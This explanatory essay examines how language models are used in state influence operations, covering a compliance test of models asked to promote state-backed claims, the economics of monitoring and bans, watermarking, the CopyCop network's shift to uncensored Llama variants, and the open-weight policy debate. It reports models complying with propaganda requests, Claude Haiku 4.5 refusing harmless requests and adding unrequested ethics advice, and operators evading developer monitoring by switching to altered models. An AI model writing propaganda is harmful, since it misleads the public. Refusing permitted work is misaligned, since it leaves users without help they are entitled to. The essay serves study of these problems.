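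A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the gap. The plainest request worked most often, so an operator needs no special skill to use the more compliant models.

A low rate of compliance could mean that a model avoids politics, so Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts supporting 50 harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-founded statements critical of China. The table shows how often six of the models promoted each kind of claim, as a percentage of responses.

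| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63 | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Part of Claude Haiku 4.5's high score comes from caution about politics in general. It refused some harmless requests, and for others it often wrote the post but added unwanted advice about journalism ethics, which counted against it. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more willing to write about harmless facts, but it also promoted nearly half of the state-backed claims. Kimi K3 seems to combine the strengths of both, but some of its caution is Chinese political censorship (last column). Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before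 the model could answer.

The test covered only English. It also left out account monitoring, so a developer whose model complied might still have banned a real operator later. Some of the state-backed claims were opinions or predictions rather than false statements of fact, such as the claim that Ukraine cannot win the war. A model that refuses to argue for these claims refuses people who sincerely believe them as well as propagandists. For most people the refusal is an annoyance, because they can write the post themselves or try another model.

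Monitoring also puts legitimate users' privacy at risk. OpenAI understood the Russian operation because its staff could read the operators' internal documents, and they could also read a journalist's or a dissident's. The company may also have an interest in the outcome, since the data-centre comments opposed construction that its business depends on. The same report covered a separate Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policy, whose accounts on X were connected to others falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI had good reason to act because the operators were hiding their identities, but outsiders have to rely on the evidence it chose to publish.

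### Marking content instead

A watermark could let platforms recognise a model's text without anyone deciding in advance who may use the model. One common method uses a secret key to influence the model's choice between equally suitable words. Over a long enough passage, this leaves a statistical pattern that software with the key can detect. Google has put a watermark of this kind, SynthID, into Gemini. OpenAI developed one for ChatGPT but did not release it, and said in 2024 that people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. A short social media comment may also contain too few words for reliable detection.

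Watermarking works only if the developer controls the model, because anyone running a model on their own computer can turn the watermark off. Propagandists can therefore avoid it the same way they can avoid other controls on hosted models, by switching to a different model.

Signed metadata on authentic material avoids that problem. A camera or a newsroom attaches a cryptographic record of where a picture came from and how it has changed since. The forger's choice of model makes no difference, because the forger does not have the newsroom's key. However, platforms have to preserve and display the record, and users have to notice it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with metadata of this kind to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

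Neither technique would have done much against the operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. People wrote most of the Social Research Center's material, and an outlet could honestly sign an article that it had accepted from an invented journalist. Checking the journalist's identity would have been more useful. One of the seven invented journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times reports that Instagram's transparency page showed his account was based in Iran.

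## Whether restriction works when open-weight models exist

What a restriction achieves depends on how much worse the operator's next-best option is.

### What monitoring costs an operator

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates the cost of that difference. It compares three ways of producing short social media posts: paying people to write them, paying people to review the output of a hosted model whose developer looks for misuse, and paying people to review the output of an open-weight model.

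A worker who earns w per hour and writes L posts per hour costs w/L per post. Musser estimated w and L from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. One operation, Cyber Front Z, offered a reporter who applied for a job the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected staff to write 200 comments per shift. Across all sources, wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of $0.44 per post.

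With a model, the worker only has to review posts, which is α times faster than writing them. Generating and reviewing one output therefore costs c = w/(αL) + IC, where IC is the computing (inference) cost. If only a share p of the outputs is usable, each usable post costs c/p. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from plausible ranges and found that a model starts to save money once about one output in four is usable. A model whose output is usable 75% of the time would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. That volume is realistic for a government, since Twitter's published data suggest that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted more before 2022.

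Monitoring adds to the cost of the hosted model. Let λ be the chance that the developer catches the operator on any one output, and P the penalty each time. Musser assumed that a banned operator loses between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, mostly in opening a new account. Each output from the hosted model then costs c + Pλ on average. If p₁ is the hosted model's usable share and p₂ the open model's, the operator stays with the hosted model only while

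(c + Pλ)/p₁ < c/p₂, which rearranges to Pλ < c(p₁ − p₂)/p₂.

With illustrative values of w/L = $0.44, α = 5 and IC = $0.01, reviewing an output costs $0.088 + $0.01 = $0.098. If p₁ = 0.90 and the open model is 90% as good as the hosted one, then p₂ = 0.81 and the right-hand side is $0.098 × 0.09/0.81, or about $0.011. Dividing this by a penalty of P = $5 gives a detection rate of about 0.2% per output, above which the operator switches to the open model. The operator has to generate about 11.1 million posts to get ten million usable ones, so monitoring can add at most about $120,000 to the operator's costs. The table repeats the calculation for other open models.

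| Best alternative to the hosted model (illustrative) | Detection rate at which the operator leaves | Most that monitoring can add over ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 6% | $3.3 million |
| Open model, p₂ = 0.45 | 2% | $1.1 million |
| Open model, p₂ = 0.81 | 0.2% | $120,000 |
| Open model, p₂ = 0.88 | 0.04% | $25,000 |
| Open model, p₂ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Better detection cannot raise the amounts in the last column, because an operator who has already left the hosted model pays nothing more. Refusals, which lower p₁, have the same limit, because an operator the hosted model keeps refusing will also switch to the open one.

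The paper's own results are similar. With no open alternative, monitoring could cost an operator up to about $3.5 million over ten million posts. With an open model 90% as good as the restricted one, and both models usable more than half the time, the maximum cost falls below $250,000. Musser's sensitivity analysis also gives $740,000 when the two models are usable 75% and 70% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the inequality, which gives a little under $100,000 at Musser's average values.

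Open models are probably close to the bottom row for short texts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones in general ability. That lag matters little for a social media post or a rewritten news story, since GPT-3 could already fill a fake newspaper in 2023. It could matter more for long conversations, which Musser did not model.

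Open models have a set-up cost, so hosted models remain cheaper for small campaigns. Musser assumed that an operator could spend $600 fine-tuning an open model to match a hosted one with a 0.1% detection rate. The open model would then be cheaper for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would save money only above roughly 410 million posts, so even governments have little financial reason to do it.

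The calculation covers only the cost of writing. Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to distribute posts may cost more, in which case access to a model matters less to the whole operation than the calculation suggests. The calculation also omits gains in quality, such as the loss of clumsy idioms that reveal foreign operators. The only penalty it includes is the nuisance of opening a new account, whereas public exposure can ruin a front organisation. An operator who foresees that risk will move to an open model sooner, so the ceiling doesn't change, and exposure does the most damage to operators who misjudge the risk.

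Many do seem to misjudge it. Musser doubted that propagandists look for the cheapest method and thought they might settle for whatever is easiest to use. In April 2023, a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently without anyone reading it first.

### How CopyCop changed models

The clearest case of displacement involves DC Weekly, the fake American newspaper that used GPT-3. John Mark Dougan, a former US marine and police officer who fled to Russia in 2016, ran the site. It belonged to a growing network that the security company Recorded Future named CopyCop. The company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reported that a dozen related sites, not counting DC Weekly, had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. Traces in the text suggested that the operators were very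 likely using OpenAI's models. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the instruction to rewrite French news from a conservative standpoint hostile to President Macron's government.

That spring, the sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems. The Washington Post described Russian documents showing that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid Dougan, and that some of the payments came after this trouble began. In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury reported that the GRU-backed Center for Geopolitical Expertise had built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it.

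By 2025 the network was running its own models, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Insikt Group thought these were probably versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, that other people had altered to stop it refusing requests. The evidence was circumstantial but came from several sources. A message accidentally published in an article gave a knowledge cutoff date that roughly matched a Llama model's. Dougan had spoken about an uncensored Llama at a meeting in Moscow, and a French television interview showed a program on his screen that called software for running models locally.

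Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested the attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Their method relies on the fact that language models tend to change machine-written text less than human writing when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite the CopyCop articles and a set of articles from the French mainstream press. All three Llama models that Insikt Group had suspected changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles. So did two models from the French company Mistral, one of which showed the strongest effect. A Google model changed the CopyCop articles more, and one from Alibaba showed no significant difference.

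These results support the Llama attribution but don't rule out other models. CopyCop may also have used Mistral models, or the two families may write alike. All seven models in the test were open-weight, so it could not show whether a hosted model would have fit equally well. One set of articles was also propaganda and the other ordinary journalism, so the differences between them may not be due only to who or what wrote them.

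Insikt Group thought the move had drawbacks, because the altered local models followed instructions less reliably and made it harder for the operators to avoid embarrassing mistakes. Icard and colleagues found leaked instructions or similar traces on 50 of the 84 sites. One article included the model's report on how it had complied with ten instructions, including ones to condemn Macron and Zelensky and to talk about Putin positively. But the network had made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models, so the switch cannot fully explain them.

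Losing access to Western models probably cost the operators some money and made their output somewhat worse, but it did not stop the network from growing. The network set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025 and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. The developers, meanwhile, lost any chance to observe the operators at work.

Other operators have stayed with hosted models, even though good open models have been available for years. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), investigators obtained recent ChatGPT and Claude invoices belonging to Artur Tevosyan, a leading figure in Politology, an organisation in the Central African Republic that Russia's foreign intelligence service controls. Some operators combine hosted and open models or use several companies' models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that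 a returning Russian operation had used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently for use with other models.

Restricting hosted models pushes some operators to open-weight models, but not all. Some stay on hosted models for convenience, even when switching would be cheaper or safer, and developers can still catch them by policing use. Withholding the weights of a new model would do little to stop an operator like CopyCop, which already has a model that is good enough.

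### Measuring marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that a study has to show an open model's marginal risk compared with closed models and older technology, not just that someone could misuse it. Their framework for assessing this risk has six steps, which apply to influence operations roughly as follows.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A network with GRU money that fills fake newspapers is a different threat from a small marketing firm that writes comments for a client.
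2. Establish the existing risk without open models. The Internet Research Agency and the early DC Weekly both managed without a language model.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms remove fake accounts because of how they behave, whichever model wrote their posts, as they did during the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Compared with a hosted model, an open one offers freedom from bans and from investigators. Compared with the open models already in circulation, a new one adds very little for an operator who wants short posts.
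5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Platforms can improve their detection of coordinated accounts, and editors can check who their contributors are. Neither measure depends on controlling a model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The answer could change if open models become much better at long conversations, or if operators find a cheap way to get people to take part in them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of different dangers and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Musser's. They credited Musser's study with a clear account of the threat and of its own assumptions, but objected that it did not examine how well existing defences work or whether cheap content has any effect in the real world. They also thought that distribution probably costs more than writing. They acknowledge that an incomplete analysis does not show that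 the risk is small. For altered sexual images of real people, they concluded that open models already added considerable risk.

The result of the fourth step depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If a regulator compares every new model with the open models already available, each release will look harmless, even though the combined effect of the releases can be large. In the illustrative example above, suppose that nine successive releases each raise the open model's usable share by five percentage points, from 0.45 to 0.90. No single release saves an operator who has left the hosted model more than about $220,000 over ten million posts, so a regulator who assessed the releases one at a time might approve all nine. Together they save the operator about $1.1 million.

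This is a good objection to judging each release in isolation, but it supports restriction only if developers hold back together, which the 2023 report identified as a collective action problem. A company that acts alone only delays the next step until a competitor releases a similar model. Open models can already write short posts, and no one can recall the copies. The objection has more force for abilities that open models still lack.

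Kapoor and colleagues point out other gaps in the framework. It does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. It also offers no way to get developers and platforms to cooperate.

### Meta, the senators and the government

These questions became political in 2023. Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and someone quickly leaked the weights. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had released the model. Meta responded to the wider debate by becoming more open, and in July it released Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use.

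In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that openness served Meta's commercial interest, since the company did not want to depend on a competitor's technology and selling access to models was not its main business.

In December 2024, Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its apps around that year's major elections. It also said that AI had given covert operators only small gains in productivity. Meta can see the fake accounts on its platforms, which a model developer usually cannot. But the fact-checkers' figure covers only false claims, and Meta had an interest in finding that open models did little harm. Its commitment to openness has since weakened. In July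 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released because superintelligence would raise safety concerns.

President Biden ordered the US government's main study of the question in October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Department of Commerce, published it as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

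The NTIA acknowledged that monitoring may not produce proof of danger until a dangerous model is already public. Its study also concentrated on models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The Llama 3 models that Insikt Group linked to CopyCop have 8 billion, so a rule limited to the larger models would have missed them. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many ordinary models.

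Federal policy then moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

### Power in a few hands

Opponents of restriction also object that it would leave a few companies in control of a technology that many people use to find information and write. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, whereas people who hold the weights can decide differently. Few organisations could build a replacement. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented computing at early 2024 prices. The NTIA likewise credited open weights with spreading control of the market and letting people use a model without sending their data to its developer, although this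 privacy protects influence operators as well as honest users.

Open weights spread power only to a limited extent. Meta still chose what went into Llama's training data, and a small number of companies still supply the chips. Outsiders also need the training data, not just the weights, to study how a model acquired its biases. Still, the objection that restriction concentrates power is much stronger against withholding weights than against policing accounts. A company that bans a propagandist from its own service leaves everyone else free to use a different model, while a general rule against releasing weights would take that choice away.

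Such a rule would also hinder people who investigate propaganda. Icard and colleagues used open-weight models for their rewriting tests and to find leaked instructions. Researchers who depend on hosted models have to work around the developer's filters and may be unable to repeat an experiment once the developer retires the model.
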